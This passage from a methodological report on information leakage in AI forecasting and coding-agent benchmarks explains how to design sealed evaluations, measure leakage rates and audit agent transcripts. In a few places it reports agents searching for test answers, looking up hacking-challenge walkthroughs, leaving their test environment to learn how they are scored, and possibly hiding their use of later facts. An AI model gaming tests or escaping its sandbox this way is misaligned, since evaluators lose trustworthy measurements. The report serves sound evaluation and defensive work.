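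A low leak rate per result can add up when an agent reads several results for one question. An agent in this study could make four searches of five results each, and about eight of those 20 results would pass the filter. If leaks were spread at random, an agent reading eight results would see at least one leak about 10% of the time (1 − 0.9863⁸ = 0.10). The share of forecasts affected is probably lower, because many of those leaks would be irrelevant to the question.

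Filtering pages also can't correct a wrong date in the question. Ma and colleagues set each cutoff to the day before the recorded resolution date. For a question about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, the recorded date was 8 June, so the filter correctly applied its rule and allowed pages from 7 June, when the press reported the result. A version of GPT-5.3 Codex that searched found the race report and was right in all three runs, while a version that answered without searching was wrong in all three.

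### Checking the agent's claims

Page filters don't stop a model from using what it remembers. Zhang and colleagues built TimeSPEC to check the claims in an agent's written reasoning, wherever the agent got them. TimeSPEC uses nearly the same procedure they use to calculate their leakage rate, which the opening section introduced.

The procedure assigns each claim to one of nine categories. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of judges on the US Supreme Court, are safe. The outcome and anything that follows from it are always leaks. Claims in the other five categories, which include events, measurements and published reports, need a date. A language model first judges whether the date the agent gave is plausible, and a web search settles doubtful cases. A vague date is read as the latest day it could mean, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023. This catches more leaks but can also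 flag legitimate claims as leaks.

An invented case shows how the leakage rate weights the claims. An agent forecasting whether a company will pay a fine makes two of them. Claim A, that a regulator is investigating, was public before t0. Claim B, that the company has paid, is a leak. The model is asked for a forecast from each possible selection of claims:

| Claims shown | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
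| A only | 40% |
| B only | 90% |
| Both | 95% |

A's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each possible order. It adds 20 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes after B, an average of 12.5. B adds 70 points or 55, an average of 62.5. Together they account for the whole rise of 75 points, and the leakage rate is 62.5/75, or 83%. In general,

leakage rate = Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where φᵢ is a claim's Shapley value and ℓᵢ is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. With 20 claims there are over a million possible selections, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the values for longer lists from at most 1,200 of them.

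One real question, as of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for tweeting about buying out Tesla. The model made seven claims, three of which described events in August. Another three concerned Musk's settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The model had dated these to late August, but a search changed the date to 29 September. The last claim, that the fine was $20 million, had the most influence. The leakage rate was 46%.

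TimeSPEC applies this kind of check before the agent gives its final answer. The agent searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with a list of dated claims. A supervising model removes claims that it dates after t0. If it removes any, the agent searches again and writes a new draft, which the supervisor also checks. The agent then makes its final forecast using only the question and the remaining claims.

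On the questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, TimeSPEC reduced the leakage rate from about 17% with date-filtered search to between 2.7% and 4.2%. Without search, the rate was under 1%. The TimeSPEC figures probably understate its leakage rate, because the supervisor and the leakage measure use the same instructions for dating claims. If those instructions lead a model to misdate a claim, the supervisor may let it through and the measure may not count it as leakage.

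On the older questions, replacing date-filtered search with TimeSPEC worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161 for Qwen3.5-35B, and by less than 0.005 for the other two models. Zhang and colleagues treat such losses as apparent skill that had come from leaks, but one of their own cases suggests that this is too simple. The task was to predict, as of 23 June 2019, the annual pay in basketball player Kevin Durant's next contract. A week later he agreed to about $41.1 million. When told only to respect the date, the model answered $41.0 million and cited the contract. TimeSPEC answered $29.5 million, which the researchers call an honest error.

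But the claims they accept as public at the time include a maximum salary of about $39.9 million for a player of Durant's experience. A forecaster who used that figure would have come within 3% of the correct answer without any leaked information. TimeSPEC either lost good evidence along with the bad or used it poorly, so its lower accuracy is ambiguous in the same way as the drops in score from filtering pages.

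A leakage rate of zero also does not prove that memory played no part. In another case, the agent had to rank five health-care shares by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, a date before anyone knew of COVID-19. TimeSPEC still put the vaccine maker Moderna first, citing its recovery during 2019. Every claim was old enough to pass the leakage check. The ranking may be a fair reading of the evidence, but a model whose training data covered Moderna's later rise could also select old facts that point to it.

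Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks remembered facts without removing them from the model. They suggest that reinforcement learning could instead teach a model to ignore facts from after the as-of date. Such training would need a check on the forecasts as well as the reasoning, because a model rewarded for citing only old facts might learn to use later ones without mentioning them. Sarkar and Vafa's test with unpredictable events could check the forecasts, because it does not depend on the reasons a model gives.

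## What the cases share, and an evaluation designed from them

The table compares the main cases of leakage from the earlier sections. The effects are measured on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared across rows.

| Case | How later information got in | What evaluators trusted | Measured effect | Remedy, and what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting with a date filter | Pages that changed after the as-of date | The search engine's date for each page | Tao and colleagues: Brier score of 0.137 with Tavily's filter, 0.224 with Tavily's results recorded live | Saving search results before the outcome. Agents can't follow leads that nobody saved. |
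| Forecasting on the open web | Reports of the outcome | The model's training cutoff | *Agentic Time Machine*: scores fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100 once a model screened the results | Screening every page. The screen misses some leaks and blocks some legitimate evidence. |
| Questions written from news | The choice and wording of the questions | The date given for each question | Paleka and colleagues: a small model with no documents got over 80% of yes-or-no questions right | Scheduled events and fixed thresholds. One-off events still need somebody's judgment. |
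| Software repair | Later commits and the public repository | The restored version of the files | Jain: 87.1% fell to 73.0% for one model and 74.7% to 54.0% for another | A sealed machine. The model may remember the fix. |
| Web research | Copies of the test's answers | Limits on access to the official copy | Pang and colleagues: scores fell by 0.1 to 5.1 points once they blocked the copies | Blocklists. They don't cover new copies. |
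| Trading | News published after the market closed | The calendar date of each headline | Wang: a gain of 32.0 basis points per trade became a loss of 6.7 | Matching news to prices by the minute. This does nothing about memory. |

### Dates that prove less than they seem to

In most of these cases, evaluators treated a date label as proof of when the content became available. The label was often accurate but didn't establish that. A page's publication date applies to its first version, and the page may have changed since. Restoring the base commit changes the files in the agent's folder but leaves later commits on the disk. A headline's calendar date gives the day it appeared, but not whether it appeared before or after the market closed. In web research, evaluators made a similar mistake about access by restricting the official copy of a test while the answers were available elsewhere.

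*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a study of leakage in automated fact-checking, kept only evidence dated no later than the claim and ignored archive copies made afterward. This rule left 54% of the claims in one set of 2,513 without evidence. Requiring proof of a date after the fact discards a lot of legitimate material, which is a good reason to save the evidence in advance.

Forecasting agents mostly come across later information by accident while researching the background, but coding and browsing agents may look for the answer itself. NIST, for example, found that some models had used the internet to find walkthroughs and answers for hacking challenges.

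The rate of accidental leaks depends mainly on the pages and the questions, so a rate measured with one agent is a reasonable first guess for another that reads about as much. But the rate of deliberate searching can change completely with the next model or a reworded prompt, as it did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on software repair. An agent looking for the answer may also try a second route when the first is closed. A forecasting agent with a shell could both come across future information by accident and search for it deliberately.

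### Purpose, date and questions

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare several forecasting agents on 300 yes-or-no questions. Each agent has a search tool, a page reader and a shell. The evaluator prepares the test in August 2026 and runs it in December.

The evaluator first writes down what the score measures. In this example, the score measures the accuracy of an agent's probabilities for public events up to three months ahead, when the agent can research everything public before 1 September 2026 except market prices. Jain likewise advises teams to decide which behaviour to measure before designing the test. Leaving out market prices prevents agents from copying the crowd's forecast and removes little evidence. In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues withheld 6.5% of search results because the results showed the question's own market price.

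The next decision is the as-of date, t0. If the newest model's stated training cutoff is 30 June, a t0 of 1 September leaves a two-month margin in case that cutoff is wrong. A longer margin is safer but leaves less time for events to resolve, so its length is a matter of judgment. The strictest version of the test admits only models released by t0, so a model released in October with an August cutoff would need a new t0 and new questions.

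The evaluator writes the questions in late August from published calendars and sets each threshold by a fixed rule. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so they can't influence which questions are chosen. Every deadline falls by 30 November, and the result must be public by then whether the answer is yes or no. If the evaluator discards the same share of candidate questions as Wang and colleagues did, it will take about 345 candidates to end up with 300 questions. Wang and colleagues also allowed only one main question for each family of related events. Ten questions about the same election provide much less information than ten about unrelated events, because an agent will tend to get all the election questions right or all of them wrong.

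After 30 November, the evaluator records each outcome from the source named in the question, and a second person checks it. Existing answer keys contain mistakes. *Agentic Time Machine* reused 61 questions from a public archive and had to correct two wrong answers, including the winner of the 2026 Japanese Grand Prix. Such errors can matter as much as leaks. A forecast of 90% for an event that happened should score 0.01, but it scores 0.81 if the answer key has the outcome reversed. If 3% of the answers were reversed, the average score of an agent that always made such forecasts would worsen by 0.024.

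### Listing the channels

A channel is any route by which later information could reach the agent. Listing the channels before building the evaluation is worthwhile because a shell gives the agent access to much more than its search tool does.

| Channel | Possible leak | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Today's ranking favours pages that later events made important | A ranking formula that uses only the stored pages |
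| Pages | The publisher has added later text | Copies captured before t0 |
| Files on the machine | Outcomes, scoring code or pages from after t0 | A new machine that contains none of these |
| Software packages | A library released in October contains September's data | Versions released before t0, with no way to download others |
| System prompt | The developer has inserted recent news | Access through the programming interface, with the full prompt saved |
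| Clock | The date of the run shows that the outcome is already known | A clock set to t0, and no run date in the prompt or in file timestamps |
| Earlier runs | Notes, cached pages or answers that another agent left behind | A new machine for each question, with no shared storage that agents can write to |
| Training | The model has learned the outcome | A t0 after every model's training cutoff, and a run without tools as a check |

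An agent that can see the current date may realize that the question has resolved and start looking for the result, as the coding agent did when it learned from the newer copy of jq that somebody had fixed the bug. Some agent software automatically adds the date to the evaluator's prompt, so the evaluator has to read the complete text that reaches the model.

Earlier runs can also leave traces outside the machine. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a forum post about a discovery by Anthropic, describes commercial websites that automatically turn search queries into lasting public pages. An agent that searches such a site can leave part of its reasoning on the web, where a later agent may find it. A sealed test prevents this, but any control run on the live web could still encounter these traces.

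*GlucoAgent* (2026), a system that forecasts a person's blood glucose, is a useful model for setting up the agent's machine because it enforces the as-of date twice. The case files leave out later data, and the program that reads them also blocks any record with a later timestamp. If one safeguard has a bug, the other should still work. The agent runs on an isolated machine with no network access, correct answers or scoring code, and scoring takes place elsewhere.

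### Saving the evidence and closing the network

The agents will search only saved pages. The evaluator could add screened results from the live web, but these seem to add little on average when the archive is large. Wang and colleagues compared agents that had both sources with agents that had only one. In the 1,308 cases where all three scores differed, the agent with both sources scored highest in 32% and lowest in 32%. A third run with no new information would have produced about the same result.

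For questions about technology, health and culture, where the web helped most, the evaluator should also save the pages of the companies and regulators involved. The archive therefore has two parts:

- A broad collection of news pages, which Common Crawl gathers without knowing the questions.
- Pages that research agents find for each question, using several search services.

The second part should take place as close to t0 as possible, because search results change quickly. When Tao and colleagues searched again after two days, 71% of the addresses were new. The evaluator could run the searches on 30 and 31 August, with t0 at midnight. Four queries for each of 300 questions on four search services make 4,800 requests. At the average price Tao and colleagues paid, these would cost about $43, not counting downloading full pages or running the research agents.

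For every page, the evaluator saves the text, address, capture time and search query, and records any failed collection as a gap. The choice of search service should not depend on the outcomes. Tao and colleagues chose their main service before making any forecasts, by rating how relevant and complete its results were.

A ranking formula based on word counts, like the one for FABench's archive, then gives every agent the same results for the same query. A search method that matches by meaning would probably find better pages, but it relies on a language model, which also needs a training cutoff before t0. If the model was trained on text from the autumn, it might rank a page higher because of something that happened in October.

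The machine should be able to reach only the archive and the server that runs the model. Some developers offer web searches that run on their own servers, so closing the machine's network does not block them. Wang and colleagues replaced these built-in search tools with their own. According to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), agents under test have left their test environment to learn how they were scored, so the boundary is also a security matter.

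The prompt can tell the agent that it is forecasting an event still unresolved on 1 September, and that its search tool contains nothing later than that date. Wang and colleagues included a similar notice. If the archive is sealed, the notice is true, and it may keep the agent from wasting its budget searching for the result.

Finally, the evaluator logs the complete prompt, every query, the list of results, every page opened, every shell command with its output, and the forecast. The log should be on a separate machine that the agent can't write to, and should include the questions that the agent refuses to answer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some of Wang and colleagues' questions, mostly about politics, so some of their runs covered only about 265 of the 287 questions. If the refused questions are harder than average, refusing them improves the score. The evaluator can decide in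 advance to count a refusal as a forecast of 50%, or compare agents only on the questions that all of them answered.

### What changes for software repair

For a coding agent, t0 differs from task to task. The evidence is the repository's history up to t0 and any discussion and documentation that the evaluator can date. Search ranking is needed only if the documentation is large. Packages become one of the most important channels for future information.

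*SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents understand a project's history, shows how to preserve that history safely. Its researchers copy the repository into an isolated environment, where its history ends at a date set for each task. The permitted commits keep their original identifiers, and agents may inspect old changes, build the software and run tests. The researchers construct the tasks in a separate environment because they need the later commits to establish the correct answer.

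The evaluator runs the project's tests on a fresh machine, as in SWE-Bench Pro V2. To check the clean-up, the evaluator can add a later commit with a unique marker to a practice repository and confirm that the marker doesn't appear anywhere on the finished machine. None of this prevents memory leakage, so the evaluator still needs recent bugs or private projects for a clean measurement.

### Control runs

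A run without tools shows how well an agent can forecast from its memory and the wording of the questions alone. The evaluator compares its score with that of a constant forecast equal to the share of yes answers. If a model scored 0.15 without tools, far better than any model in ForecastGym did without evidence, the evaluator should suspect that it remembers outcomes or that the questions reveal them. Giving the same questions to a model that finished training years earlier would help separate these explanations, because that model can't remember the outcomes.

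A poor score without tools doesn't fully rule out memory, because a model may be unable to state an outcome but still know where to look. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) studies this possibility with 48 comparisons between companies. It measures which company's events after the as-of date a model remembers better, then checks whether revealing the companies' names shifts the agent's research towards that company. In the forecasting test, the evaluator could at least compare which sources older and newer models open for the same questions.

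An unrestricted run gives the agents the same questions in December with full access to the web. Its score is a rough upper bound on what an agent could score through leakage. This bound is rarely 100%. In *Agentic Time Machine*, agents with full access still missed some answers because pages had disappeared or moved behind paywalls, searches missed pages that still existed, or the agents misread or distrusted what they found. If an agent's score in the sealed test is close to its unrestricted score, the evaluator should look for a leak before reporting that the agent is an excellent forecaster. The unrestricted runs should come last, on separate machines, so that nothing from them reaches the sealed test.

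Planted facts test the barrier directly. Before building the archive, the evaluator adds 100 invented pages with capture times after t0. One might report that a central bank raised its interest rate to 3.17%, a figure that no real page contains. If that figure appears in a search result, it must have come from the planted page. The pages should include difficult cases, such as a page with an old publication date, one with no date, and an old article beside a box of recent headlines. If none of the 100 pages appears in search results, the failure rate for pages like these is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

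The evaluator should also plant 100 legitimate pages that an overly broad filter might remove, such as schedules and predictions from August, and count how many the agent can still find. Both tests should be done in a separate trial run, because an invented interest rate could mislead an agent in the scored run. With the same setup, the evaluator can also do the check described in the section on trading by altering the later pages and confirming that the recorded queries still return identical results.

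NIST warns that spot checks of transcripts may miss rare behaviour such as cheating, and recommends AI tools that can search every transcript. In its own review, people confirmed each successful case of cheating that NIST reported. People also need to read a random sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag, because otherwise nobody knows what it missed. The reviewers should not see the agents' scores, which could make them more suspicious of good forecasts.

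The last control is a set of 50 questions that are still open in December. Each agent forecasts them once with the live web and once with a new archive saved the same day. No outcome exists yet, so neither version can leak one. The evaluator can compare the two sets of forecasts immediately, and large differences suggest that the archive lacks evidence that agents would normally find. When the questions resolve, the scores show whether that evidence helped. With only 50 questions, this comparison can detect only large effects, because the margin of ±0.003 that FutureSearch reported for 1,810 questions grows to about ±0.018.

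### An error budget

Let L be the share of questions on which a leak reaches the agent. If the leaking questions are otherwise similar to the rest, the expected score is

(1 − L) × clean score + L × leaked score

El Lahib and colleagues measured Brier scores of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with strongly leaking ones. If an agent sees strongly leaking pages for 20% of the questions and clean pages for the rest, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.242 + 0.2 × 0.108 = 0.215. The apparent improvement of 0.027 over the clean score is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four models that Tao and colleagues ranked.

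The calculation illustrates only the scale of the problem, because the figures come from different sets of questions and El Lahib and colleagues' experiment probably overstates the effect of a leak in an ordinary test.

To estimate L, the evaluator audits a random sample of transcripts. If a share L of them contain leaks, the probability that n random transcripts are all clean is (1 − L)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean transcripts needed to rule out a leak rate of L or more with 95% confidence:

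n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L)

For small L, this is roughly 3/L.

| Share of questions with a leak (L) | Expected Brier score | Apparent improvement | Clean transcripts needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.242 | 0 | – |
| 1% | 0.241 | 0.001 | 299 |
| 2% | 0.239 | 0.003 | 149 |
| 5% | 0.235 | 0.007 | 59 |
| 10% | 0.229 | 0.013 | 29 |
| 20% | 0.215 | 0.027 | 14 |

Suppose the evaluator wants leaks to change the score by no more than 0.005. With these figures, L must stay below 0.005/0.134, or 3.7%, and showing that it does takes 80 clean transcripts. The transcripts have to come from the same agent, because another agent may search differently.

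The formula treats the 300 transcripts as a sample of everything the agent might do. An evaluator who wants to know only about these 300 can check somewhat fewer. For example, 189 clean transcripts are enough to rule out three or more leaks among the 300, whereas the table lists 299.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor catches every leak. If the auditor catches only a share r, L in the formula becomes r × L. With a detector that catches 83% of leaks, like the one Wang, Zhang and colleagues built, the evaluator would need 96 clean transcripts instead of 80. With the judge in *AIA Forecaster*, which caught 64%, the evaluator would need about 125.

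The audit may find leaks. Two in 80 transcripts, for example, would give an estimated leak rate of 2.5%, but the true rate could be as high as 7.7%, enough to improve the score by about 0.010. The evaluator should then remove the leaking pages and rerun the affected questions, as Anthropic did for BrowseComp. Rerunning only the sampled questions would leave leaks in the others, so the evaluator also has to find and close the faulty channel, then rerun every question it could have affected.

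Leakage is only one of several sources of error in the final score. The table uses the 3.7% tolerance for leaks and assumes, as in the section on finance, that the squared error has a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions.

| Source of error | Assumption | Effect on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 3.7% of questions | 0.005 too good |
| Errors in the answer key | 1% of answers reversed, on forecasts of 90% for the true outcome | 0.008 too bad |
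| Chance, for one agent's score | 300 questions | ±0.023 |
| Chance, for the difference between two agents | 300 questions, scaled from FutureSearch's comparison | ±0.007 |

Chance affects a single agent's score much more than a leak rate of 3.7% does. Adding questions would reduce the effect of chance but not the effect of the leaks.

The comparison between agents is more sensitive to leaks because both agents answer the same questions, so much of the chance variation cancels out. Leaks also cancel if they help both agents equally, but an agent that searches more widely may find more of them. If 5% of one agent's questions leak and 20% of the other's, the second gains an unearned advantage of 0.15 × 0.134, or 0.020, which is nearly three times the margin of error for the difference. The evaluator should therefore estimate L separately for each agent, because a shared test environment doesn't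 guarantee a fair comparison.

### Reporting checklist

A report on the evaluation should include:

- **Purpose:** the ability that the score measures, and any evidence that the evaluator withheld, such as market prices.
- **Models:** the exact version of each model, its release date, its stated training cutoff and the margin before t0.
- **Questions:** who wrote them and when, whether the writers could see the outcomes, the latest deadline, the share of yes answers, and how many candidates the evaluator dropped and why.
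- **Evidence:** the search services, the dates of capture, the number of pages, the failed collections and the ranking formula.
- **Channels:** the bound on each channel, including any that the evaluator left open.
- **Instructions and tools:** the complete prompt, the tools, the limit on their use and the software that ran the agent.
- **Missing forecasts:** how many questions each agent refused or failed to answer, and how the evaluator scored them.
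- **Scores:** the results of the sealed run, the run without tools, the unrestricted run, the live set and a constant forecast, each with a margin of error.
- **Planted facts:** how many later pages the evaluator planted, how many reached the agent, and how many legitimate pages the filter blocked.
- **Audit:** how many transcripts people and AI tools read, what share of known leaks the reviewers caught, how many leaks they found, and the resulting upper limit on L for each agent.
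- **Versions:** how many versions of each agent the developer tried on these questions before the final run.
- **Access:** which questions, pages and logs outsiders can inspect, and who has checked any that remain private.
- **Expiry:** the latest training cutoff that a model can have and still take the test.
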